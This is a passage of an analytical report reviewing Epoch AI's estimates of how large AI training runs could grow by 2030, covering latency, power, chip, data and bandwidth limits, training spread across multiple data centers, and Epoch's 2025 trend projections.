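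This is too generous, because a cluster that large would have to split each multiplication across several servers, and messages between servers are slower than messages within one. In Epoch AI's example, 300 million H100s train one model, with 16 servers taking part in each exchange. The delay rises to about 50 microseconds per multiplication and 400 microseconds per layer, and the largest possible run falls to 7e30 FLOP.

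The obvious remedy is to use larger batches, and so fewer of them. Each update averages the corrections computed from all the tokens in a batch, so a larger batch gives a more reliable average. Beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens improve the average so little that they are mostly wasted. OpenAI researchers found in 2018 that this size rises as a model gets better. From their result, Epoch conjectured that batches could grow with the cube root of model size, so that a model eight times larger could use batches twice as large. Epoch put the limit at 2e30 to 2e32 FLOP with batches fixed at 60 million tokens, and at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP with growing batches. It used the second range as its estimate but called the assumption of growing batches speculative.

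A simpler calculation in Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a similar answer from different inputs. It assumes a three-month run, a 120-layer model, 9 microseconds of delay per multiplication and batches of 4 million tokens, the size used for GPT-3. The largest possible model then has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2e31 FLOP to train. The calculation keeps the depth and batch size of 2020-era training for a model thousands of times larger. Epoch expected this to make little difference, because deeper models and bigger batches have opposite effects on training time that should roughly cancel out.

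The calculations also differ in the number of multiplications per layer, with two in the simpler one and four in the main one. Halving the delay would raise the limit about threefold. That hardly matters for 2030, since even the low end of the range is 15 times the size of a 2e29 FLOP run.

### When chips spend their time moving data

Epoch AI also estimated a much lower threshold that does matter. With 2024 hardware and methods, a three-month run larger than 2e28 FLOP couldn't use its chips efficiently, because training compute grows with the square of model size, while the arithmetic in one batch grows only about in proportion to it. To finish on time, a developer has to spread each batch over more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix. Halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data to be moved only fourfold. Eventually the chips spend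 most of their time waiting for memory and for one another.

A run of 2e29 FLOP is ten times this threshold, and the headline estimate assumes that chips still achieve 40% of their peak speed. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI mentions a version of this problem, which it calls the memory wall, and expects it to limit training before latency does on current hardware, but doesn't include it among the four limits. A longer run would help, because fewer chips would share each batch.

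Larger batches would help more. Epoch cites a 2024 finding by Zhang and colleagues that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the dataset. For a 2e29 FLOP run, which needs 820 trillion tokens, their formula gives batches of about 180 million tokens, three times GPT-4's rumored maximum. This faster growth moves the efficiency threshold from 2e28 to about 3e30 FLOP, well beyond the trend. The 2e29 figure therefore depends partly on batch sizes growing faster than Epoch's main assumption. Little research on the question had been published, though Epoch suspected that the leading developers had better results of their own.

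Better hardware is a less promising solution because latency has improved more slowly than any other measure of chip performance since 2017. Developers could also connect servers more directly, put more chips in each server, or build shallower models. For Llama 3.1, Meta modified Nvidia's communication software and said the change saved tens of microseconds. Delays between separate data centers are far longer, but they occur only once per batch.

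### Combining the limits

For each input to its simulation, Epoch AI chose low, middle and high values, treated them as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and fitted a smooth distribution through them. The Monte Carlo simulation then drew at random from these distributions many times. The 80% intervals leave out the lowest and highest tenths of the results.

Correlations between inputs affect the data estimate as well as the power estimate. If the web has more text than expected, it probably also has more images and video, so Epoch gave each pair of these stocks a correlation of 0.7. This is one reason the data interval is so wide. Run length has a correlation of -0.7 with improvement in chip efficiency, because developers have less reason to hurry when chips improve slowly. Its correlation with growth in chip production is +0.5, which seems to be the same sign error as in the power estimate.

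In its power estimate, Epoch took the smaller of what power would allow and what network connections between sites would allow, then the larger of that and the figure for the best single campus. A run has to satisfy all four limits, so the lowest one sets its maximum size.

| Limit | 80% interval (FLOP) | Central figure | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | about 2e29, from 8 GW for six months | 100 |
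| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | 9e29 (median) | 50 |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 8e28 from today's web text alone | 3,300 |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | 7e30 in the 300-million-chip example | 33 |

Power is the first limit a training run would reach, because its range is the lowest. Epoch AI thought it would be easier to relax than the next limit, chip production, because many companies build power plants while a few control chip packaging and memory. With enough lead time and money, a developer might get past the power limit and reach the chip limit, which is about four times higher. The power estimate covers only the US, and Epoch noted that developers might build elsewhere. China had added over a terawatt of generating capacity in the previous decade.

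Data has the widest range by far because the formula squares the token count, which magnifies any error in it. The bottom of the range is below the trend, so Epoch's estimate leaves a real chance that human-made data would run short before 2030. Epoch ranked data behind power and chips as a constraint because most of the range is above the trend and because synthetic data, which it had excluded from the estimate, could make up a shortfall.

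### Reading the 2e29 figure

Epoch AI concluded that runs of up to 2e29 FLOP would "likely" be feasible by 2030, and its introduction used "very likely" for the same increase in scale. Its intervals imply a lower probability. The power interval centers on 2e29 on a logarithmic scale, so the chance that power alone allows a run of that size is about 50%. By the same method, the chance is about 80% each for chips and data, and latency is no obstacle. If the limits were independent, the chance of satisfying them all would be about one in three. Since power and chips tend to rise together, the chance is somewhat higher, but it can't exceed the 50% for power. "Likely" therefore depends on a judgment that the power estimate is too low. Epoch had reasons for that judgment, since it based the estimate on utility forecasts that companies could exceed, but the judgment isn't a result of the simulation.

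Extending the trend of fourfold annual growth for six years, from training runs of about 5e25 FLOP, also gives 2e29 FLOP. This calculation is largely independent of the supply estimate because it uses no data on power plants or chip factories, and the supply estimate makes little use of data on past training runs.

The supply estimate and the trend share some inputs. The share of chips that Epoch assigned to training assumes that training compute keeps quadrupling, and its range of run lengths assumes that runs keep getting longer, as they have in the past. Utilities' forecasts also reflect how much electricity they expect AI companies to want. But most of the inputs are separate, so it's reasonable to treat the supply estimate as a real test of the trend.

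The test was easy to pass, though. The top of the power interval is 100 times the bottom, so any growth rate from about 2.7-fold to 5.8-fold a year would have led to a 2030 run inside it. The two central figures match largely by coincidence, because the power ceiling and the trend happen to cross at about the end of the period Epoch AI chose to study. Under its central assumptions, AI data center power grows 47% a year and chips do 28% more work per watt each year, so for runs of a fixed length the ceiling rises about 1.9-fold a year, while the trend rises fourfold. The ceiling would be about 1e29 FLOP in 2029, twice the trend, and about 4e29 FLOP in 2031, half the trend.

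The agreement is therefore good evidence that no physical limit had to stop the trend before the last year or two of the decade. It does little to support 2e29 as a prediction, because the supply estimate shows only that fourfold growth would fit, not that growth will stay at that rate. Epoch AI's lower trend figure from 2025, 1e29, leaves more room under the 2024 ceiling.

Epoch estimated that the chips for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion, or about half that if the run took six months. It left open whether anyone would spend this much, but thought it plausible if AI became able to do a substantial part of the work for which employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year.

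## Training one model across several sites

In its power estimate, Epoch AI assumes that a developer can train one model in several data centers at once. Without that assumption, the estimated limit for 2030 falls from 2e28–2e30 FLOP to 1e28–3e29 FLOP. The assumption matters most for a run as large as the trend predicts, which would need about 6 GW. That is more than the power of the largest campus Epoch thought likely, but less than the 8 GW it thought one developer could gather nationwide.

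"Several sites" can mean buildings on one campus, campuses in one region, or data centers across a continent. Buildings on one campus usually share a grid connection, so linking them makes a bigger machine without adding much available power. Campuses in one region can use different substations, but they still depend on the same power plants and transmission lines. Only sites hundreds of kilometers apart can draw on separate regional grids, and Epoch's national figure depends on linking such sites.

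### How sites share the work

Developers already divide each batch of tokens among thousands of chips, and they can divide it among data centers in the same way. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its part of the batch to compute a gradient, a list with one suggested correction for every parameter. The sites then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. This method, data parallelism, suits distant sites because they communicate only once per batch. A developer can also split a model's layers, or single matrix multiplications, between chips, but the chips must then exchange results many times per batch.

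The standard way to average the gradients is a ring all-reduce. Each of M sites in a ring cuts its gradient into M equal pieces and sends one piece to the next site, which adds its own numbers for that piece and passes the total on. After M - 1 rounds, each site holds the finished total for one piece. Another M - 1 rounds carry the finished pieces around the ring until every site has all of them. In total, each link carries 2(M - 1)/M times the size of the gradient, which is less than twice the size of the gradient, however many sites there are.

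Connections between chips inside a data center are much faster than connections between data centers. Nvidia's software therefore combines the gradients within each site first, exchanges only the combined results between sites, and then distributes the total within each site.

If the sites send 8 bits per parameter, the time for one exchange is

time per update = 16N / F + 2L

where N is the number of parameters, F is the bandwidth of each link in bits per second, and L is the time a signal takes to travel once around the ring. The first term depends on bandwidth and the second on distance.

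### The delay limit and the bandwidth limit

To test how distance limits training, Epoch assumed a deliberately pessimistic layout, an 11,000 km loop of fiber joining the main data center hubs in the US. Signals in fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, so one trip around the loop takes 55 milliseconds, and an update, which needs two trips, takes 110. The sites could make about 240 million updates in 300 days. With Epoch's batch size of 60 million tokens, the run would process 1.4e16 tokens, which corresponds to about 6e31 FLOP under the Chinchilla rule.

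Signal delay between sites would allow a run 300 times the size of the one on trend, so it isn't the limiting factor. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need only about 14 million updates at the assumed batch size. Even if the chips sat idle while signals were in transit, they would lose 17 days of a 300-day run.

Bandwidth is a tighter limit. Epoch first considered a link managed by one Marvell Teralynx 10, a data center switch that handles 51.2 terabits per second (Tbps). Sending the updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters over this link takes about 5 seconds. A 300-day run then has time for about 5 million updates, or 300 trillion tokens, which is the amount of data a model of this size should have under the Chinchilla rule. The run uses 3e28 FLOP. A larger model's updates would take longer to send, leaving time to train on less data, so this is the largest run that one switch per link can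 support.

Epoch solved its equations numerically, but without the small delay term they have a simple solution. Let B be the batch size and T the length of the run in seconds.

- The number of updates is T divided by 16N/F, which is TF/16N.
- The number of tokens, D, is that number times the batch size, or BTF/16N.
- Under the Chinchilla rule N = D/20, so D² = 1.25 x B x F x T.
- Training compute is 0.3 x D², which gives

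largest run = 0.375 x B x F x T

The bandwidth limit on training compute rises in proportion to batch size, bandwidth and duration. With a batch of 60 million tokens, 51.2 Tbps of bandwidth and 300 days of training, the limit is 3e28 FLOP, as Epoch found. The delay limit grows faster, with the square of batch size and duration.

Links between data centers can have far more bandwidth than one switch provides. Based on a network Google had already built, Epoch thought 8 to 32 switches could serve each pair of data centers. Switch bandwidth had been growing 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year, which would bring a single switch to 380 to 850 Tbps by 2030. Epoch estimated a bandwidth of 4 to 20 petabits per second (Pbps; one petabit is 1,000 terabits) for 2030, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. With the same batch size, the formula gives a roughly similar range, from 5e29 FLOP for 4 Pbps and a two-month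 run to 1e31 for 20 Pbps and nine months.

Epoch concluded that bandwidth was unlikely to be a major constraint compared with power. However, the formula assumes that the links are busy for the whole run while the chips keep computing. If the chips must wait during each exchange, a developer will want exchanges to take up only a small part of the run, and the limit falls accordingly. If exchanges take 5% of the run, 4 Pbps supports only about 1e29 FLOP in 300 days, below the trend.

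### A 10 GW run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's later study, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, sets that stricter condition. It designs a 10 GW training run across the eastern US, with data centers beside 23 gas power plants that each have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber joins the sites. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year. Epoch doesn't expect these particular plants to be available, but uses them to show that a developer could find 10 GW across many sites. It also cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing grid could supply 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their power use for 22 hours a year.

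The cluster would hold about 51,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which were current in 2025. At 30% utilization, they could complete 5e28 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch imagines pretraining a mixture-of-experts model on 2,000 trillion tokens. The model has 72 trillion parameters but uses 4 trillion for each token. Each batch holds 1.1 billion tokens, a size Epoch extrapolated from a 2025 paper by Bergsma and colleagues, and takes the chips nearly 5 seconds to process. The sites must exchange gradients in less than 250 milliseconds to keep the run from getting more than 5% longer.

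Links of 6 Pbps would be enough. The gradient is 1.15 petabits at 16 bits per parameter, and the sites send it both ways around the ring at once, so each link carries only one gradient's worth of data in each direction. That takes about 190 milliseconds, and the trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 Tbps.

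The network would still be cheap compared with the rest of the project. Epoch estimates that the fiber would cost $290 million, mostly for digging, and the switches $120 million. The $410 million total is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and the racks would cost another $150 billion. Getting permits to lay cable through many states may be harder than funding the network.

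Both of Epoch's calculations fit one formula. The number of training tokens per parameter cancels out, leaving

largest run = 0.375 x B x F x T x s / r

where s is the share of the run that the sites spend exchanging gradients, and r is the model's total parameters divided by the number it uses per token. For a dense model r is 1, and for Epoch's mixture of experts it is 18. Mixtures of experts need more bandwidth because the sites have to send corrections for all the parameters, while the amount of computation depends only on those in use. The table shows the bandwidth that each link would need for a 2e29 FLOP run, ignoring delay.

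| Assumptions | 300-day run | 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 60-million-token batches, links always busy | 0.3 Pbps | 1 Pbps |
| Dense model, 60-million-token batches, 5% of time | 7 Pbps | 21 Pbps |
| Mixture of experts, 60-million-token batches, 5% of time | 120 Pbps | 370 Pbps |
| Mixture of experts, 1.1-billion-token batches, 5% of time | 7 Pbps | 20 Pbps |

All but one of these cases fall below or close to the 4 to 20 Pbps that Epoch expected by 2030. The exception is a mixture of experts with batches of 60 million tokens, about the maximum that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The argument for spreading a large pretraining run across a continent therefore depends on very large batches working well, and the evidence that they do is an extrapolation. A formula from Zhang and colleagues, which Epoch cited in another study, gives batches about a quarter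 as large for the same amount of data.

A developer can partly make up for smaller batches. The sites can begin sending the gradient for the model's last layers while they are still computing the rest, so exchanges can take much more than 5% of the time without slowing the run as much as they otherwise would. The developer could also use more fiber, since most of the cost is in the digging, or have the sites exchange updates less often than once per batch.

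### Synchronizing less often

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), the best-known method of this kind. Each site starts from the same weights and trains on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their weights, and a second optimizer applies the average as one large update. This optimizer uses momentum, meaning it carries over part of the previous update, and the researchers found that this gave much better models than simply averaging the weights.

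Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original DiLoCo experiments ran up to 500 steps between exchanges, cutting traffic by up to 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues. With gradients compressed to 4 bits, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

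The copies drift apart between exchanges, and the drift gets worse with more sites. Using results published by Charles and colleagues in 2025, Epoch estimated that a developer training across eight sites would need 1.5 times as much compute as at one site to get an equally good model. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites, Epoch estimated that the developer would need about six times as much. On the same curve, the 23 sites in the 10 GW design would need about 1.8 times the compute, whereas using fast fiber would delay training by only 5%. A company that can afford the fiber would have little reason to train this way.

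Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo beats ordinary data parallelism in some settings and works better as models get larger, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review of the governance issues.

Google's 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also did better than Epoch's estimate would suggest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters scored about the same on standard tests of language and image understanding whether they were trained on eight separate groups of chips or with ordinary data parallelism. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization (Douillard, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, 2026). Models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% on a set of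 benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training.

These runs were far smaller than a 2030 run would be if the trend continues. The 5-billion-parameter model that Google trained on a trillion tokens took about 3e22 FLOP, nearly seven million times less. The improvement with model size is encouraging, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) also criticizes most studies for comparing only how well models predict text and giving little evidence of how they perform after fine-tuning. Google's benchmark scores partly address this criticism.

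Other work loosens the synchronization further or targets larger models. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets sites share updates without reaching an exact common average, and reports that training progresses about as well as under standard DiLoCo, or slightly worse. *DiLoCoX* (2025) targets models above 100 billion parameters on slowly connected clusters and claims a 357-fold speedup for distributed training.

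Small companies have used these methods to train models over the ordinary internet. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, took about 6e22 FLOP. Its machines worked independently for 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. By late 2025 the largest such runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional ones, but Epoch found that compute for the distributed runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that rate they would take five and a half years to catch up.

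Epoch doubts that training runs over the internet will catch up with the largest runs this decade, mainly because volunteers and small firms would struggle to gather enough chips. For a high-end comparison, it uses Bitcoin, whose mining hardware is worth about $30 billion, roughly the cost of a single gigawatt AI site. Internet training therefore adds little to the size of the largest run feasible by 2030. Its methods are more useful as a fallback for a large company whose links between sites turn out to be too slow.

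### What developers have done

Several developers have trained, or say they can train, one model in more than one building. The distances vary widely.

| Distance | One-way signal time | Known examples |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings on or near one campus, a few kilometers | under 0.03 milliseconds | Google's Gemini 2.5 |
| Sites in one region, up to about 100 km | up to 0.5 milliseconds | none confirmed |
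| Sites across a continent, 1,000 km or more | 5 milliseconds or more | Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter test; Google's 12-billion-parameter run |

Google has the longest public record of training across sites. It wrote in its 2023 report on the first Gemini models that it trained Gemini Ultra on chips "across multiple data centers". *Multicluster training* says that Google grouped the chips into pods of 4,096, gave each pod a copy of the model, and kept the pods synchronized within and between data centers. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, said the training used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Google didn't say how far apart the sites were, so Gemini Ultra is good evidence that synchronous training works across buildings but weak evidence that it works across grids. Epoch describes the data centers used for Gemini 2.5 as nearby buildings, and guesses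 that there were two to four, drawing about 40 MW in all.

OpenAI has disclosed less. Its *Introducing GPT-4.5* says only that the company trained the model on Microsoft Azure "supercomputers", in the plural. ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5*, a summary of OpenAI's account, lists training across several clusters among the new techniques and looser synchronization as a possible next step. Neither source shows that the clusters were in different places.

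In the clearest published test of long-distance training at the speed of a normal run, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, first in one data center and then split evenly between two about 1,000 km apart. The split run kept over 96% of the original speed. This is good evidence that distance alone slows training only slightly, but the cluster was about a fifth the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

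Microsoft has made the strongest claims about scale. In October 2025 it opened a Fairwater data center near Atlanta and linked it to another Fairwater site in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at about 700 miles. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the sites will work together on a single training job over a dedicated network. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, said the largest models already need several data centers' worth of infrastructure. Microsoft chose distant locations because of land and power, as Epoch anticipated in its 2024 estimate.

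Microsoft hasn't named a model that it or OpenAI trained across both sites. *Infinite scale* (2025), a technical post Microsoft published with the announcement, also describes the network as a way to move different kinds of work, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, to wherever chips are free. Moving work this way is useful but much less demanding than running one synchronous job across sites. OpenAI says it trains frontier models on Fairwater supercomputers and at its site in Abilene, Texas, using the same networking technology in each, but doesn't say that any single run has used both.

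Microsoft says it laid 120,000 miles of fiber across the US in a year. If that counts each strand separately, as is common in the industry, and if Microsoft had laid all of it between Wisconsin and Atlanta, the link could carry about 4 Pbps at the capacity per fiber that Epoch assumed, which is the bottom of Epoch's range for 2030. The real link must have less of the new fiber, because Microsoft spread it around the country, though it also repurposed older cables.

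### Why a developer might still prefer one site

Training across distant sites requires more equipment that can fail, more complicated software, and separate permits and construction crews at each location. Future training methods that need constant communication also might not work across distant sites, whereas any method that does will work on a single campus. Epoch therefore expects companies to build the largest campuses they can, and to link distant ones mainly for runs above 10 GW or when they can't get enough power in one place. Data Center Richness, an industry newsletter, similarly interprets Google's 2026 results as a way to use scattered capacity that won't replace the largest clusters.

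The power estimate requires only that developers can spread training across sites when a campus runs out of power, not that they prefer to. Utilities may push them toward it, since a utility that builds for a single 5 GW customer takes a large loss if that customer fails, and US requests for grid connections above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process.

Failures are a bigger problem for very large runs than for runs spread across distant sites. In ordinary synchronous training every chip waits for the slowest, so one fault can stop the whole run. Google simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year, so that with 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. At that size, a conventional system spent 27% of its time on useful work, or 58% if it could drop faulty groups of chips. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups reached 88%, because a failure in one group doesn't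 stop the others. At 2.4 million chips, the conventional system that drops faulty groups fell to 40%, and Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups fell to 80%.

A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP would need about that many chips if each were eight times faster than an H100. Google called the simulated failure rate aggressive and ran its real experiments on thousands of chips, so the simulation may overstate the problem. If the failure rate is realistic, a single synchronous run would fall well short of the 40% utilization in Epoch's estimates even on one campus, and splitting the run into loosely linked groups of chips would be a remedy.

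Slow chips can cause the same kind of waiting. Google mixed two generations of its chips, one up to 18% slower than the other, and added random variation in speed. When every group of chips waited for all the others, the system spent 84% of its time on useful work. Letting the groups proceed without waiting raised this to 100% but cut the model's average score on image tests from 37.6 to 25.7. A brief wait, fitted into time when the network would have been idle anyway, restored the scores and kept the chips busy all the time. However, the model had only 2 billion parameters.

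Security is another drawback, though Epoch doesn't list it. In data parallelism every site holds the full weights, so a run across 23 data centers gives a thief 23 places to steal the model from, and the developer has to protect all of them during training. Methods that split the model between sites would avoid this but need far more communication. Pluralis, a company that trains models over the internet this way, makes it practical by compressing the data passing between layers up to 100-fold, and has published models of about 8 billion parameters. A developer that serves its models from many data centers already has to protect copies in all of them, so the extra risk is mainly to unreleased models.

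Reinforcement learning reduces many of these problems. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts, and a chip can do that without exchanging anything with chips elsewhere. Each site needs a recent copy of the weights and sends back text. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit business internet connection. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the sites can keep working with weights a few updates old. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines spread over the internet to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Those machines used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the weights.

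If the largest run of 2030 had the same split, a 6 GW run would need only about 1.2 GW of closely linked chips, which would fit on one campus according to Epoch's 2024 estimate. The other 4.8 GW could be almost anywhere. However, the four-to-one ratio comes from a small run that discarded many of its attempts, and Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that moving much of the work out of a few very large data centers would also make large runs harder for governments to monitor.

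## Epoch AI's 2025 projections: trend growth to about 1e29 FLOP

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the supply of power, chips and data would allow. For its three 2025 projections, it instead extended the past growth of training runs to 2030, then considered whether anything was likely to stop that growth. The first, in May, projected how many large models developers would train, and the second, in August, projected how much electricity the largest runs would need. The third, *AI in 2030*, published in September, gave the figure of 1e29 FLOP.

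### How much power the trend implies

Epoch prepared the August forecast, *Scaling Intelligence*, under contract to EPRI, so it isn't an outside check on Epoch's other work. The method fits on one line:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in run length x growth in energy efficiency)

Longer runs and more efficient chips lower the power needed, as in the 2024 estimate. In Epoch's example, each year compute grows fourfold, runs get 26% longer and efficiency improves by 40%. Power then grows by a factor of 4 / (1.26 x 1.4), or about 2.3, a year. That is close to the 2.2-fold annual growth in power that Epoch measured for the largest runs since 2018. GPT-4's cluster drew about 22 MW, while the one xAI used for Grok-3 had a peak capacity of about 150 MW.

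For the forecast itself, Epoch estimated a range for each of the three rates.

- **Training compute** has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018 (90% confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9), and Epoch assumed that this would continue.
- **Energy efficiency** improved 26% a year across 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023, but 40% a year among nine of the most widely used AI chips. Epoch took the average, 33%, as its low estimate. The high estimate, 52%, adds a complete switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training over five years, which would double the work done per watt. Epoch cautioned that developers may not get the full doubling.
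- **Run length** had been growing 26% a year among notable models and about 50% a year among the largest. Many runs already last about 100 days, and developers are in a hurry to release new models, so Epoch assumed growth of only 10% to 20%. At 15%, a 100-day run becomes a 200-day run by 2030.

Epoch sampled at random from these ranges and got median power growth of 2.6-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2.2 to 2.9. It concluded that the largest runs would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

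The projected power also depends on the starting point. Epoch describes its baseline as around 100 MW in early 2025, but five years of growth at those rates would turn 100 MW into 5 to 21 GW. The published range fits a start of 80 MW, where Epoch's trend line was at that date. Record holders alone would have given Epoch too few data points, so it fitted the line to the five largest models at each point in time and then raised it to approximate the record holder. Grok-3 was well above the line at 150 MW, and the same growth from there gives 8 to 31 GW.

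Epoch also made a simpler forecast, the "historic baseline", which leaves out the three factors and extends the 2.2-fold growth in power. It gives about 4 GW, the bottom of the range. The main forecast is higher because Epoch assumes that training runs will stop getting much longer, so developers will need larger clusters to keep compute growing 4.2-fold a year.

Epoch AI acknowledged that a limit on run length could slow the growth of compute, rather than make power grow faster to compensate, and gave this as its reason for including the baseline. In a podcast that Epoch AI released, one speaker expected compute to grow only 2.5- to 3-fold a year once runs stop lengthening. People who agree that runs won't get much longer can therefore still disagree about whether 2030 will bring more power or less compute than the historical trend.

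The forecast does not account for supply. Epoch wrote that it isn't clear whether 10 GW training runs will be feasible by 2030, even spread over several sites, and referred readers to its 2024 report for the supply question. The data center plans Epoch listed reach 2 to 5 GW by 2030, which covers only the bottom of the forecast range. The top of the range, 16 GW, would be more than 1% of US generating capacity.

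EPRI and Epoch used several methods to estimate total US power capacity for AI. Most extend recent growth in chip sales or in big cloud companies' spending, and give 50 GW or more by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025. The lowest estimate, 30 GW, uses a Bloomberg forecast that AI investment will grow only 5% a year, and matches what Epoch expected in 2024. If one training run could use 26% of the total, as Epoch assumed in 2024, 50 GW would allow 13 GW for it, compared with 8 GW in the 2024 estimate. But estimates based on past spending don't account for whether utilities can connect everything companies may want to build.

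### From past runs to 1e29 FLOP

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute to 2030 and projects that the largest training run will then use about 1e29 FLOP. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that much computation.

Epoch also describes 1e29 FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of "today's leading models". Five years of fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, but that reaches 1e29 only if the leading models of 2025 had used about 1e26. Epoch had already estimated higher figures a month earlier, in the white paper for EPRI, putting Grok-3 at roughly 4e26 FLOP and GPT-4.5, less certainly, at about 2e26. For Grok-3, Epoch thought xAI had used at least 100,000 H100s for perhaps 120 days, which comes to 4.1e26 FLOP at 16-bit speed and 40% utilization.

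A 1e29 FLOP training run would use 250 times as much compute as Grok-3. If compute grew fourfold a year from Grok-3's release in February 2025, a developer would reach 1e29 in early 2029. If nobody reaches it until the end of 2030, growth will have slowed to about 2.5-fold a year. The 1e29 figure is therefore a modest reading of the trend, probably because it follows the leading models as a group, as the power forecast does, and the record holder, Grok-3, was some way ahead of the group.

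Epoch estimates that such a run would need about 10 GW of power. That assumes power keeps growing 2.1-fold a year from the largest runs of 2025, which used more than 100 MW. At that rate, 150 MW in early 2025 becomes 10 GW in late 2030. Epoch also presents what it calls tentative evidence that runs may have stopped getting longer, and cites reports that training for leading models has settled at around two months.

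These three numbers are consistent. Epoch's 2024 efficiency trend gives 425 W per H100-equivalent, so 10 GW could power about 24 million of them. Running for 60 days at 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, they would complete 1e29 FLOP. The on-trend run in the 2024 report would use 6 GW for about seven months to reach 2e29 FLOP. The run in the 2025 projection has half the compute but needs more power because it is much shorter.

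The two-month figure is hard to reconcile with the white paper, in which runs grow to about 200 days. A 10 GW cluster running for 200 days would complete about 3e29 FLOP. Epoch's uncertainty in 2025 about run length therefore changes the projected FLOP by more than the difference between its 2024 and 2025 headline projections.

### What could stop the trend

In the 2024 report, Epoch AI calculated a range for each limit and compared the ranges with the trend. In *AI in 2030*, it takes the trend as the default and looks for an obvious reason to expect a departure from it. Epoch AI defends this approach by noting that extending the trend from 2020 would have predicted the largest run of 2024 fairly well.

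**Investment** is the uncertainty that Epoch takes most seriously. A cluster for a run on trend would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. (Epoch's *What will AI look like in 2030?* says "over $100B".) Training a single model would cost much less, in the billions, because the cluster would then be used for other work. Epoch argues that developers could afford the cluster if their revenue keeps growing about threefold a year, since it would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. It also says that existing spending plans are consistent with the trend until 2028. But on a path to 1e29 FLOP in 2030, the largest run in 2028 would use only about 6e27, so most of the increase comes after those plans end and depends on revenue that developers haven't earned yet.

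**Power** is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028, according to Epoch AI, and later shortages seem solvable with solar panels and batteries, off-grid gas plants, and training spread over several sites. But the full report also says that runs above a few gigawatts may be logistically impossible by 2030. A 3 GW run lasting two months would reach about 3e28 FLOP, a third of the projected 1e29.

Epoch AI found that training datasets had grown 2.7-fold a year, faster than the doubling that the Chinchilla rule calls for when compute quadruples, and wrote that developers could plausibly exhaust public human-written text before 2027. In the shorter version of the report, the text lasts until "at least 2027". The date depends on how much text there is. If datasets grow 2.7-fold a year from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they pass 100 trillion in 2026 and 500 trillion, the amount of web text that Epoch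 AI counted in its 2024 report, around the start of 2028. The text would therefore run out before 2027 only if the stock is near the low end of Epoch AI's range.

Epoch expects developers to replace the missing text with images, video and, above all, synthetic data. It notes that OpenAI's models were writing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or some 36 trillion a year. A 1e29 run would need 580 trillion under the Chinchilla rule, though OpenAI's output has probably grown a great deal since. Epoch's better argument is that reasoning training uses more compute per token because it involves so much inference, so a developer could spend 1e29 FLOP on far fewer tokens. The resulting model might not be as good as one trained on 580 trillion tokens of human writing, and Epoch says it is uncertain how broad the benefit would be.

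A developer might also move chips from training to inference. Epoch found that inference had been using 60% to 80% of the compute at large developers, which it considers close enough to an even split. It expects training and inference compute to grow together, citing Erdil's argument for spending equally on the two.

Epoch thinks that faster algorithmic progress would, if anything, encourage developers to use more compute rather than make large runs unnecessary. Algorithms were already becoming more efficient throughout the period in which compute grew fourfold a year.

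The argument about algorithms is stronger than the one about power after 2028. The first is based on fifteen years of data, while the second lists things companies could do but doesn't estimate how many gigawatts they would add. The report has no counterpart to the 2024 power interval, so it doesn't show how far above or below the physical limit a 1e29 run would be.

### Low and high scenarios

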